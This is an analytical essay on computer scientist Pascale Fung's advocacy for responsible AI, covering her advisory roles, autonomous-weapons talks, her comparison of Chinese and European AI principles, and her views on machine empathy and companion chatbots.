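# Pascale Fung's public advocacy for responsible and ethical AI

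## Who Pascale Fung is and what she has argued as an adviser

Pascale Fung is a computer scientist and chair professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) who works on speech and language technology. Since the mid-2010s, she has argued publicly for AI that is safe, reliable and suited to different cultures. She recalled in Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Empathy?* (2022) that when she entered the field in 1988, researchers were still trying to get machines to recognise phonemes, the single sounds of speech. Soon afterwards, she worked at the American firm BBN on a system, funded by the US Department of Defense, that let fighter pilots use weapons by voice command while flying. She said she and her colleagues gave the ethics little thought because the technology seemed so elementary.

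From 2018 to 2024 Fung directed HKUST's Centre for AI Research. Her HKUST page also lists a 2022 consultancy on responsible AI at Meta and a 2023 visiting research post at Google. She then became a senior director at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. According to her own newer site, she later co-founded AMI Labs, where she is chief research and innovation officer. AMI Labs builds world models, systems that learn to predict how a situation will change. Much of her advice has concerned an industry that has also employed her, which raises a question about her independence that is better discussed alongside her recent technical work.

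Three terms recur in that advice. Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI so that people foresee its harms, limit them and answer for them. AI ethics principles are lists of values, such as fairness and privacy, that developers promise or are obliged to respect. AI governance is the broader set of laws, standards, institutions and company procedures that determine how people may build and use AI. For example, a bank states a principle when it declares its lending software "fair". Governance would include a law that requires the bank to test the software on different groups of applicants and lets a regulator fine it for skipping the test. Fung's work as an adviser has mostly been about moving from stated principles to this kind of governance.

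### Her advisory roles

Fung has belonged to four bodies that bear directly on this problem. None of them can make law.

| Body | Her role | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Future Councils of the World Economic Forum | Member from 2016, on the council for AI and robotics | Advise the Forum and put experts in a room with officials and executives | Set rules for states or companies |
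| Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit | HKUST's representative from 2017 | Work out good practice among companies, universities and civil society groups | Force a member to follow it |
| Working group of the IEEE, an engineers' association, on organisational governance of AI | Member, undated | Draft a recommended practice for organisations that use AI | Oblige any organisation to adopt it |
| Expert network of the UN advisory body on AI governance | Member, undated | Supply expertise to people who make recommendations to the UN | Bind governments |

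Membership is weak evidence of influence, because a committee member may have drafted a standard's central clause or done very little. Fung's HKUST page lists her as a member of the IEEE group and the UN network but doesn't describe what she contributed to either. Her own site gives a little more detail about her involvement with the World Economic Forum. It lists talks there on talking machines (2015) and on whether robots can be our friends (2016), and a council meeting in Dubai in November 2017.

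The end dates are also uncertain. Her HKUST page lists her roles at the Forum and PAI as continuing to the "present", but the biography on the same page still lists her as director of a centre that she left in 2024. Her current World Economic Forum profile lists her AMI Labs post but no council. According to a biography for the Privacy Conference 2018, the EU, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates had also invited her to advise them, but the biography does not include what she told them.

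There are records of what she argued or proposed, or at least of the subject, on two occasions: a PAI meeting in Berlin in October 2017 and a UN meeting in Geneva six months later.

### The Berlin proposal

Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google with its laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded PAI to study good practice in AI and to give companies and outsiders a place to discuss it. HKUST was the first Asian institution to join. Fung, then PAI's only Chinese member, attended its forum in Berlin on 23 and 24 October 2017, which covered safety, security, labour and the social effects of AI. HKUST reported that she proposed an Asian alliance there to promote ethical AI in the region. She also argued that ethical principles need translating into practical guidelines that respect each country's culture and history.

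HKUST argued for the alliance on the grounds that China, South Korea and Japan had become a major centre of AI development, with ageing populations and, in China, a vast number of users and many engineers. The university did not say so, but its argument implies that if a group of American companies and mostly Western universities defines good practice, it will be doing so for products whose users, and increasingly whose makers, are elsewhere.

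Her point about guidelines applies, for example, to a robot that keeps an old person company and records what it hears. Two countries may both endorse privacy as a principle and still disagree about whether the old person alone can consent to the recording or whether the family in the same flat has a say. Somebody has to write a rule that settles this, and it is reasonable to want that person to know how families in the country live.

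But a government could use the same reasoning to justify weaker protection as tradition. A guideline that fits local custom can look the same on paper as one that excuses a local abuse, and Fung's proposal, as HKUST reported it, had no test for telling them apart. She returned to the problem in a 2021 article on Chinese and European principles.

There is no sign that the alliance was ever formed. HKUST described only a proposal and mentioned no partner institutions or reply from PAI, and nothing on Fung's own list of public activities matches it. The closest entry is a seat on the advisory board of a research network on AI for social good, a joint project of the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific, Google and an association of Pacific Rim universities. The network is regional and concerned with beneficial AI, but it is not an alliance for writing guidelines. The "present" on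 Fung's page suggests that HKUST remained in PAI until at least 2024, if she kept that line up to date.

PAI's dependence on its founders has drawn criticism from inside. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, saying it had not found that PAI changed its member companies' attitudes. The complaint is more about power than good faith, because a forum that companies fund and can leave is much better at finding out what they would accept than at making them accept anything else. Fung's second documented role, by contrast, was in a body whose members are states and which is supposed to produce law.

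### The Geneva Conventions as a model

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons, and its member states decide by consensus. In December 2016 they set up a group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, roughly weapons that can find, select and attack a target without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Fung on a panel of five on 12 April 2018. The official record, UNODA's *Chair's summary of the discussion*, describes the panelists as independent experts. The chair asked them, among other things, which technologies would reach the battlefield first and whether a complete loss of human control could ever be acceptable.

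Little of what Fung answered survives. The summary reflects it only in a delegate's question about how to keep these technologies from malicious use, which the delegate linked to her "point about AI education". Her 2018 conference biography described her as an "expert advisor" on the UN panel, but the record supports only an invited appearance. She later recalled facing ambassadors from 200 countries. Wareham (2018) counted 84 countries in *Report on Activities*, a record of the meeting for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

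Her argument about weapons comes instead from the 2022 Carnegie Council interview. The interviewer, Anja Kaspersen, who headed the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office at the time of the panel, asked whether people could safely interrupt an AI system once it was part of a larger military one. Fung replied that this is always possible, and that the difficulty lies more in governance than in technology. She said military AI already has its governance because the Geneva Conventions apply to any weapon, including ones nobody had imagined when states wrote them. The remaining work, she said, is to establish, rule by rule, where a machine may decide and where a human must. She called the Conventions "a very good model for AI governance", but added that "the whole story is not that simple".

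Fung evidently used "the Geneva Conventions" to mean international humanitarian law as a whole, the body of rules on conduct in war. The two rules most relevant here are distinction, which requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians, and proportionality, which forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Conventions also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it.

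UNODA's summary includes an example of what mapping could look like. Delegates discussed an underwater vessel, still in development, that would compare its sonar readings with a register of ships and hold or divert its torpedoes if the match was a civilian ship. If this way of applying the rule of distinction works, it is because ships are large, few and registered. A man running across a street in a besieged town is in no register, and whether he is a fighter may depend on what he did a minute earlier. Proportionality is harder still, since it requires a judgement of how much harm is too much.

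Fung wanted other industries to have rules in place before the technology arrives, as in the military case, and her main civilian example was medicine. A drug needs approval before it can be sold and a doctor needs a licence to practise, so rules already exist when AI enters a hospital. She attributed even the shortage of patient data, which had held up her own work on cancer, to strong governance. She also wanted AI products to carry warnings as medicines do, so that a smart speaker, for instance, would come with an explanation of when it is listening and how to turn it off.

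Fung overstated one part of the comparison. She said that many diagnostic settings rule out deep learning, the training of large neural networks, because doctors will not accept a result that nobody can explain. But in April 2018, the month of the Geneva panel, the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a neural-network system that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. Its makers had shown in a clinical trial that it worked. The decision weakens her claim about explanation but somewhat supports her larger one, since the regulator was already in place and knew what evidence to ask for.

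Her example of the reverse order was internet companies, which grew so fast that governments everywhere have been writing rules after the fact, often needing help from the people who built the systems. Her favourite case was a recent Chinese order that made companies let users switch off recommendation engines, the software that chooses what a person sees next. "We just didn't think of building that before," she said. This weakens her argument a little, since a late rule still changed the product. Relying on builders to help write the rules also raises the same difficulty as PAI, because the people who understand a system best usually have a stake in how lightly the law treats it.

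The laws of war work very differently from the medical system Fung compared them to. A drug regulator can refuse a product, and the manufacturer must accept the decision. Under Article 36, the state that wants a weapon reviews it itself, and some states, including the United States, have never ratified the protocol that contains the article. It is also unclear whether such a review is feasible. Mary Cummings of Duke University, who was on the panel with Fung, spoke of how difficult autonomous systems are to certify, and a delegate asked whether a legal review was still possible in that case. The Conventions are therefore a good model of rules general enough to outlast a technology, but a much weaker model of enforcement than the medical system.

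### The case for a new treaty, and the talks in 2026

Hardly anyone disputes Fung's starting point. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*, the UN expert group's 2018 report restated that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. The dispute is over whether existing law is enough. Fung did not address that question in the interview, and nothing she said rules out a treaty, but her emphasis on existing law was close to the position of the main military powers. By Wareham's account, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiating new law at the April 2018 meeting, while 26 states wanted a ban. China backed a ban on the weapons' use but not on their development or production.

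Human Rights Watch (2018) doubted that the technology could comply with distinction and proportionality at all. It also invoked the Martens Clause, which protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience when no treaty covers a case. A machine could in theory pass every technical test and still violate the clause. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes a related point about blame. "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law," its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Hinds holds that the commander stays responsible, as existing law provides and Fung also argues, but the worry is how a commander can answer for a choice that no person made.

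Some delegates in 2018 directly challenged the idea of mapping. UNODA's summary records the view that nobody can simply program a machine to comply with humanitarian law, so states need additional measures to keep humans in control. It also records that "human control" is not itself a duty under that law, though states might derive it from existing duties. This seems to me the strongest argument for new rules, because Fung's mapping exercise assumes that existing law already specifies where a human must be involved, and on this reading the law doesn't specify that.

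There is also a precedent in the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which members of the same convention adopted before any army had fielded such weapons. The campaign cited this case in its report on the previous meeting, Wareham's *Report on Activities* for November 2017 (2018). General humanitarian law already applied to lasers, but states wrote a specific ban, presumably because a general rule leaves each army to decide what counts as unnecessary suffering.

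No such ban on autonomous weapons is close. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the United States largely favoured leaving individual states to set controls in line with humanitarian law. More than 100 states wanted new law, arguing that these weapons raise entirely new challenges, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which also cited the Guardian. But all 128 parties had to agree, and Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold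 a machine accountable'* (2026).

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording of the conference's decision changed on the last night. At the start of the week, a majority supported a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft mandate was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument" containing prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and the conference adopted a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

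The intermediate drafts are more relevant to Fung's argument than the result. According to Løvold, one draft would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This is very close to the mapping Fung described in 2022, yet states could not agree to negotiate even on those terms. They had the rules first, as she wanted for every industry, but still argued over what those rules require of a machine. The expert group is due to report back in 2028, and any one member can still block a binding text.

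## Her comparison of Chinese and European AI principles

In 2017, Fung asked for AI guidelines that respect each country's culture, but she offered no way to tell a cultural difference from an excuse. Four years later, she and Hubert Etienne, a doctoral candidate in AI ethics at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, compared the AI principles of China and the European Union, a case where that distinction matters a great deal. The World Economic Forum published the short version, *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?*, in November 2021. The longer paper, *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, came out the same month.

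By then, more than 160 documents had proposed ethical principles for AI. Their similarity worried Fung and Etienne, because two people can sign the same principle and understand it differently. The longer paper also argues that people from different moral traditions often disagree even about which question to ask. For example, one parent may ask whether pupils agreed to a camera in their classroom, while another may ask whether it helps them learn.

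### Two lists from 2019

The European list comes from non-binding guidelines published on 8 April 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. Its seven requirements are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Ten weeks later, an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight principles, also non-binding: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

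Fung and Etienne compared the two texts, traced differences in wording to philosophy and history, and used opinion surveys to support their claims about public attitudes. In their reading, the Chinese principles encourage good practice and direct developers towards a better society, in the spirit of the Confucian ideal of harmony. The European principles start from the individual and set limits to prevent harm, so that progress does not come at particular people's expense. They argue that Europeans also want protection from the state, while Chinese citizens mostly trust theirs.

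| Subject | EU text, as Fung and Etienne read it | Chinese text, as they read it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Protect people at risk because of gender, ethnicity, disability and so on | Upgrade all industries, narrow gaps between regions, prevent data monopolies |
| Fairness | AI "must be fair" | Eliminate prejudice "as much as possible" |
| Transparency | Processes have to be transparent | Keep improving transparency |
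| Safety | Have a fallback plan in case something goes wrong | Keep improving safety |
| Privacy | Protect personal data from companies and the state | Protect personal data from companies |

A close reading of this kind can rely too heavily on a few people's wording to describe the moral outlook of a civilisation. The Chinese committee had seven members, including executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report on Chinese AI governance from the Berlin research institute MERICS. MERICS also noted that some of the Chinese principles closely resemble the EU guidelines, and took this as a sign that Chinese researchers were already studying European work. Some of the similarity may therefore come from borrowing.

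### Fairness, and a problem of translation

Fung and Etienne call the European approach Kantian, meaning that it lays down duties to meet from the start. They see the Chinese principles as an ideal that developers can approach by degrees. Suppose a bank's lending software turns down women more often than men with the same income, and applicants from poor inland provinces more often than equally reliable ones from the coast. Under the European wording, the bank would have to check how the software treats women as a group and, if it treats them worse, should not use it until someone has fixed it. Under the Chinese wording that Fung and Etienne quote, the bank could launch the software as long as it kept reducing the bias. The inland applicants would also get more attention, because the Chinese text addresses regional disparity.

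The two approaches can be partly combined, since the bank can test its software by sex and by province. But anyone who combined the two texts would have to choose between holding the software back until it is fair and releasing it on the understanding that it will improve.

The Chinese text may not be as soft as this. The phrase "as much as possible" appears in China Daily's English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It does not appear in the *Translation* (2019) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy into English, where developers are simply to "eliminate bias and discrimination". The best-known example in the comparison therefore depends on a qualifier found in only one of the two translations. On safety, the China Daily version is the stronger one, since it says safety "should be ensured", while in DigiChina's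 version safety should only receive "close attention".

The contrast partly holds. Both translations ask developers to keep improving transparency, and the Beijing AI Principles, which a Chinese research institute had issued a few weeks earlier, ask for systems that are "as fair as possible". But the European text is also softer than "must be fair" suggests. Collibra's *The EU's AI ethics guidelines require trustworthy data*, a software company's guide to the text, quotes the expert group as asking practitioners to "always strive to adhere" to fairness and its other general principles, which is close to the Chinese text's call to keep improving. The Chinese text also flatly prohibits illegally collecting personal data and using AI for illegal activities.

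One English translation of China's 2017 AI plan caused worse trouble than this. According to Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, the translation described China becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the industry. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, replied that the plan referred to one global centre among others.

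### Robots as pets, robots as rebels

Fung and Etienne explain the difference in tone about safety partly by the stories people grew up with. They argue that the Chinese imagination sees robots as pets and companions. Western audiences know them from *Blade Runner*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, which are in the tradition of cyberpunk, science fiction that pairs advanced technology with social decay. Someone who expects machines to rebel will want a fallback plan. Wright (2022), who summarised the longer paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports its historical explanation that China missed the cyberpunk wave because it was closed to the outside world before the 1980s.

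The explanation is appealing but hard to test. The call for fallback plans may instead reflect ordinary engineering practice, since engineers also want them for bridges and power stations, without any influence from film. Chinese discussion of AI ethics also draws heavily on Western fiction. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, a study of posts on WeChat and elsewhere, found that writers cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics more often than any other set of principles. Asimov invented the laws for his robot stories, and the first forbids a robot to harm a human. Of the WeChat writers, 30.1% cited American sources, 8.4% European ones and 28.9% both. Several academic papers posted there discussed the EU guidelines at length. People who write about AI ethics are not typical of the public, but AI principles are usually drafted by people like them.

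### Privacy and trust in the state

Fung and Etienne are blunter about privacy. They write that European data protection law shields people from the state as well as from companies, while in China "the state retains full access". They say Europeans find this shocking but Chinese citizens readily accept it. They compare it to the way Chinese parents routinely look at their children's personal information to guide and protect them, and trace both practices to the Confucian tradition of trusting the heads of family and state.

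None of this is in the Chinese principles. The privacy clause mentions neither companies nor the state, in either translation. It calls for limits on how personal information is collected and used, and for ways to withdraw consent, which as written could bind government bodies as well as companies. Fung and Etienne were describing Chinese practice here, and MERICS supports them. It found that China's data rules restrict companies but leave the government with nearly unrestrained power to use citizens' data for public security and policing.

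Fung and Etienne rely on surveys in which Chinese respondents "have consistently shown the highest trust in their government", but general trust in government is weak evidence that people accept a particular camera. In a 2019 survey that MERICS cites, over 70% of respondents worried about privacy violations as facial recognition spread. In 2018 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said that people in China cared less about privacy than others do and would more readily give it up for convenience. Social media users fiercely criticized the remark. The public also criticized monitoring apps during the Covid-19 outbreak.

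Some of this evidence fits their account, since people who see the government discipline companies have some reason to trust it. Much of the anger was aimed at companies, and regulators often responded. When users of the face-swapping app ZAO protested in 2019 about how it used their data, the authorities ordered its parent company to take corrective action. A visitor also sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its facial recognition entry system and won.

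Still, trust counts as consent only if people could also refuse. People can sue a wildlife park, but a case against police surveillance would be much less likely to succeed, so the lack of such cases proves very little. Survey respondents in a one-party state also have reason to be careful about what they tell an interviewer. And a national average is almost no guide to the views of the people the state watches most closely. MERICS describes software built to pick out Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in video footage, and reports at least one million Muslims held in camps in Xinjiang. The majority's trust cannot count as consent from these Muslims. The comparison with parents also fails here, because parents' access ends when the child grows up.

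MERICS and Fung agree that the same words mean different things in the Chinese and European texts, but they disagree about why. MERICS reads "societal security" in the Chinese principles as stability on the Communist Party's terms, ahead of individual freedom, and suspects that human-machine harmony may be meant to prepare society for more monitoring. In that reading, the difference comes from who holds power, while Fung and Etienne attribute more of it to Confucianism.

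The political explanation is stronger on this point. South Korea and Japan share much of the Confucian inheritance, yet the EU has recognised both countries' data protection as adequate by its own standards. It recognised South Korea's in December 2021, a month after the article appeared. Fung and Etienne's own history also supports the political explanation. They describe how the May Fourth Movement of 1919 rejected Confucian values in favour of "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy", the Cultural Revolution attacked them again, and later leaders promoted the "harmonious society" as a national identity. If political leaders revived the tradition, its place in an official document is at least partly a policy choice.

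Culture still explains part of the difference. MERICS reports that Zeng Yi, a scholar who sat on the Chinese committee, drew on traditional philosophy for a set of principles about harmony between humans and machines. But the tradition doesn't determine what the state may do with people's data. Gabbott cites Joseph Chan of the University of Hong Kong, who argues that Confucianism can support human rights, and points out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also speaks of duties to the community. This suggests a rough version of the test that Fung's 2017 proposal lacked. A practice can more reasonably be called a local custom if the people it disadvantages could refuse or change it.

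### Common ground

Fung and Etienne did not think the differences were contradictions. They argued that AI researchers everywhere train in the same scientific method, which China adopted along with other Enlightenment values in 1919. Both texts refer to UN Sustainable Development Goals, such as reducing poverty and inequality. The longer paper also refers to international standards. They concluded that because the two sets of principles differ in detail and complement each other, they "may ultimately benefit from being adopted together".

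Shared scientific training is the weakest of these. Researchers in Paris and Shenzhen can measure a face recognition system's error rate the same way, but that measurement can't determine whether the police should have the system. The UN goals are broad enough for almost any government to endorse. The link to them is also looser than it looks in English, because the China Daily version names the goals while DigiChina's refers only to sustainable development.

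Technical standards are more promising, because countries can agree on how to test software for bias or what a company must document even if they want the software for different purposes. Fung joined an IEEE group drafting such a standard. Tom Abram of the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris, interviewed in ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), notes that China is very active in standards bodies, which are among the last international forums where the United States still takes an active part. But he adds that China uses them to promote its own norms. A standard for camera networks covers how to build them, and the biggest seller of cameras has a large say in what it requires.

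Joint adoption looks hardest on the issues where it would matter most. The longer paper warns that people can use the same words and understand them differently, yet it calls the values universal at their core. Both claims can be true if that core is small. Nearly everyone opposes unfairness, but people disagree about what is unfair and who must change their behavior. To agree on a joint text on privacy, China would have to either accept limits on its own police or persuade Europe to leave the police out of the text.

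Governments tried something similar that month, when China joined the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in adopting a recommendation on AI ethics, under which AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The recommendation isn't binding, so a state can adopt it without changing what its police do. Five years later, Abram describes social scoring and facial recognition in public places as more widely used in China than in Europe.

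Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to the ministry whose committee wrote the Chinese principles, summarized the article in *China, EU Could Cooperate More in AI* (2021). The summary reported the similarities, the scientific tradition, the UN goals and the hope of cooperation, but left out the difficult passage about the state's full access to personal data.

The two sides are more likely to agree on specific rules if each can keep its own reasons for them. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues in China and Britain recommend this approach in a paper that Gabbott describes, arguing that misunderstanding damages trust between the regions more than fundamental disagreement does. The laws that followed include a rule of this kind that imposes real requirements, though others may be open to the usual objection that they are too vague to require anything.

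### What the two governments did next

In the longer paper Fung and Etienne expected that China would not regulate AI broadly before harm had appeared. Read narrowly, the prediction has held up. China's government announced in 2023 that it would draft a comprehensive AI law, and in July 2026 Abram said that adoption might still take some time. In the meantime China has regulated one application after another, an approach he calls vertical governance:

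- Rules on recommendation algorithms came at the end of 2021, a few weeks after the paper. Fung later praised the off switch that Chinese rules required.
- Rules on deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or sound, followed in 2022 and required clear labels.
- Rules on generative AI services in 2023 covered training data and content and brought in licensing for models.
- In 2025 came a requirement to label most AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata, and a draft on AI companions with protections for minors.

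Together these cover a large part of the AI that consumers encounter. Regulators did not always wait for harm. They were reacting to ZAO when they regulated deepfakes, and to public worry about companion chatbots, but they issued the 2023 rules while chatbots were still new. Abram says the aim is to regulate such problems early, ideally before they become widespread.

There were signs in 2021 that China would go further by law than the soft tone of its principles suggested. Its 2017 plan had called for an initial system of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025 and a comprehensive one by 2030. In July 2021, four months before the article, the authorities published a draft opinion on ethics in science and technology. According to slides published by TU Wien, the final version of March 2022 called for work on legislation in AI and medicine, among other fields, and for turning important ethical norms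 into law.

The EU instead passed a single law, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk, and its preamble repeats the expert group's seven requirements. Its first bans applied from February 2025, almost three years after China began enforcing rules on algorithms. Abram mentions later decisions by the European Commission to adjust the Act's timetable, which the Commission defended partly on grounds of competitiveness. The contrast between an encouraging China and a strict EU doesn't fit these developments well, since China now makes companies register algorithms and label their output, while the EU has been giving its companies more time.

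The two systems have come closest on labelling. Like China's rules, the AI Act requires AI-generated content to be identifiable. Abram says China's AI rules in general are mainly meant to maintain social stability and control over information. In Europe the aim is more to let people know what they are looking at. Similar rules with different motives are the kind of agreement that ÓhÉigeartaigh and his colleagues had in mind. Abram thinks Europe could also learn from China's registry of algorithms, though not copy it as it stands.

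Fung and Etienne's contrast between the role of the state in China and Europe has held up much better than their contrast between encouragement and prohibition. In Abram's summary, EU law mainly protects citizens from abuses by the state, while Chinese regulation gives the state legal power to protect society, and its political order, from everyone else. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in the month the article appeared, applies to government bodies, but MERICS had judged from the draft that it was unlikely to limit their surveillance because they could always invoke national security or the public interest. The EU's AI Act has similar exceptions. It restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places but allows it in some serious cases, and it does not cover AI used only for national security.

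## Her views on machine empathy and human control

Fung works on conversational AI, systems that talk with people in speech or text. Some complete a task, such as booking a ticket, and others mainly keep a person company. She has worked for years on giving both kinds machine empathy, a programmed ability to recognise someone's emotion and respond appropriately. In 2015 she wrote about robots with hearts, but by her 2022 Carnegie Council interview she insisted that robots have no hearts, and she used this point in her arguments about people's attachment to machines and about who controls AI.

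### The empathy module

Fung described the design in November 2015 in Scientific American's *How to Build an Empathetic Robot*. An intelligent machine, she wrote, is a set of software modules that each do one job. The empathy module reads emotion from a person's face, voice and words, then determines how the robot should respond. To teach it about stress, her group recorded students answering 12 increasingly stressful questions in English, Mandarin and Cantonese. With about ten hours of speech, the algorithms recognised stress correctly 70% of the time, which she said was close to what human listeners manage. Comparing the words with the voice also helps to detect sarcasm, such as when someone sighs while saying how glad they are to be working all weekend.

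Her students combined these parts in Zara the Supergirl, an on-screen cartoon character who asked people about their earliest memory or their mother and tried to guess their personality after five minutes. A year later, *Should we build robots that feel human emotions?* (Fung, 2016) described a faster way to recognise emotion in speech. Older systems first measured 1,000 to 2,500 characteristics of the voice that engineers had chosen, which caused an unnatural delay. Her team's neural network learned the useful characteristics from examples and could recognise a dozen emotions in real time.

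None of this requires a machine to feel anything, but Fung's language at the time suggested that one might. In the magazine article, she called the module the robot's heart and promised machines that would be "our caregivers, our teachers and our friends". In *Can we ever build a robot with empathy?* (2015), she imagined robots sacrificing themselves to save a person's life, "the ultimate act of empathy". But a robot destroyed while following a rule has made a sacrifice only if its survival mattered to it. In 2016 she wanted "mutual empathy" between people and robots, and left open whether a robot could be sentient because researchers don't know what makes humans sentient.

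In 2015, Fung proposed a machine that would take the minutes of a meeting, detect tension in the room and tell a joke. It would now run into legal trouble in the EU, where one of the AI Act's first bans covers systems that infer people's emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Why a machine cannot return affection

In the 2022 interview, Kaspersen asked whether engineers could code empathy at all, given that it seems to require compassion. Fung's answer has four steps:

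1. Empathy in a machine is a function. Engineers can build it in, as they build a machine to vacuum a floor.
2. Compassion contains an intention. People empathise with each other because they want to.
3. Nobody knows how to encode that intention, so the machine has only the function.
4. People who empathise with each other become attached. A machine that responds with empathy doesn't, because there is no intention behind the response.

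She now called the robot's heart "just a metaphor".

The third step is the weakest. Fung explained in the same interview that a neural network learns to translate from pairs of sentences, without anyone teaching it grammar. If training can produce abilities that nobody programmed, then the fact that engineers don't know how to encode intention doesn't prove that a trained system has none. She was also inconsistent about whether the gap is permanent. She saw no future in which machines would question their own existence, but said that engineers cannot encode intention or compassion "yet".

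Her conclusion about attachment is still reasonable for the companions she was describing. She has said that a person meditating alone is still coming to understand something, while an idle machine understands nothing. Likewise, a chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it does not miss that person between messages. Her argument is also compatible with the function being useful by itself. Her group built a virtual companion for travellers in Hong Kong's two-week hotel quarantine. It chatted with them, guided them through exercise and meditation, and tried to gauge their mood. Travellers may benefit from that whether or not the companion cares about them, and their quarantine has an end date.

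Her example of the danger was an elderly person who keeps a robot companion indefinitely. Sony's robot dog Aibo had been on sale for years when the company tried to discontinue it, and elderly owners in Japan begged Sony to keep maintaining their dogs. Fung said Sony then made a new generation for them. This took longer than her account suggests, since Sony stopped production in 2006, ended repairs in 2014 and released a new model only in 2018. In *This is why AI has a gender problem* (2019), she had mentioned the same affection purely as a success, but three years later she saw "an upside and a downside" to it.

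Fung's argument corrects the false belief that machines have feelings, but this may not protect people much, because they can become attached to a machine even when they know it feels nothing. Her 2019 article describes Japanese men who went on a "date" with the android Erica and blushed while flirting, although they knew what it was.

### Companion chatbots

A protest much like the one over Aibo took place in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o as it launched GPT-5. Users complained, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. They had become attached to GPT-4o through conversation alone, though it had no body and was not sold as a pet.

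The research on whether such attachment hurts people is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, though their evidence is mainly about short-term effects. Fang and colleagues (2025), a group from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

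The most serious allegations are in lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months in intense conversations with one of its chatbots. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death. The case does show that Fung's example was too narrow. She worried about elderly patients, but the best-known claims of harm concern teenagers who were using ordinary consumer products without a nurse or doctor nearby.

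She also did not address a conflict of interest. Most commercial systems have an empathy component, she told Carnegie Council, because they "need to engage the user". *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a review of empathy in robots, cites earlier experiments in which empathic behaviour could make people interact with a robot for longer. If a company earns more when people stay longer, attachment is close to the purpose of its product, and the company has little reason to reduce that attachment unless a law or lawsuit forces it to.

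### Warnings and off-switches

The medicine-style warnings, listening notices and off-switches that Fung proposed suit smart speakers well. Owners have a clear interest in not being overheard, but they don't know when the speaker is listening and can turn it off once they are told.

Leaflets and off-switches work less well against attachment. A leaflet helps a person decide whether to start using an AI companion, but the attachment forms months later, when stopping has become painful. An off-switch has a similar weakness. Aibo's owners could always turn their robot dogs off, but they feared that Sony would end the service. It would have helped them if Sony had been required to keep repairing the dogs for a fixed period, or to give long notice before stopping. For a lonely teenager, limits on how the product behaves would probably do more than a switch, and the draft Chinese rules on AI companions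 move in that direction by protecting minors.

China's rule on recommendation engines, which Fung cited as a successful off-switch, is a little weaker than her description of it as "a quite extreme measure" suggests. Companies must offer either a way to switch recommendations off or an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics, so they can comply without a complete off-switch. The existence of the rule is also not evidence of how many people use these controls, which protect only those who find and use them.

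### "We built them"

Fung also applied the distinction between function and intention to large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. She said in 2022 that nobody had yet seen the limit of what they could do, that the risk of harmful text was real, and that her whole field should work on algorithms to filter and control their output. But she was confident that this would work. "We built them. We can control them," she said, and moments later, "we better control them," moving from a prediction to a duty as if one guaranteed the other.

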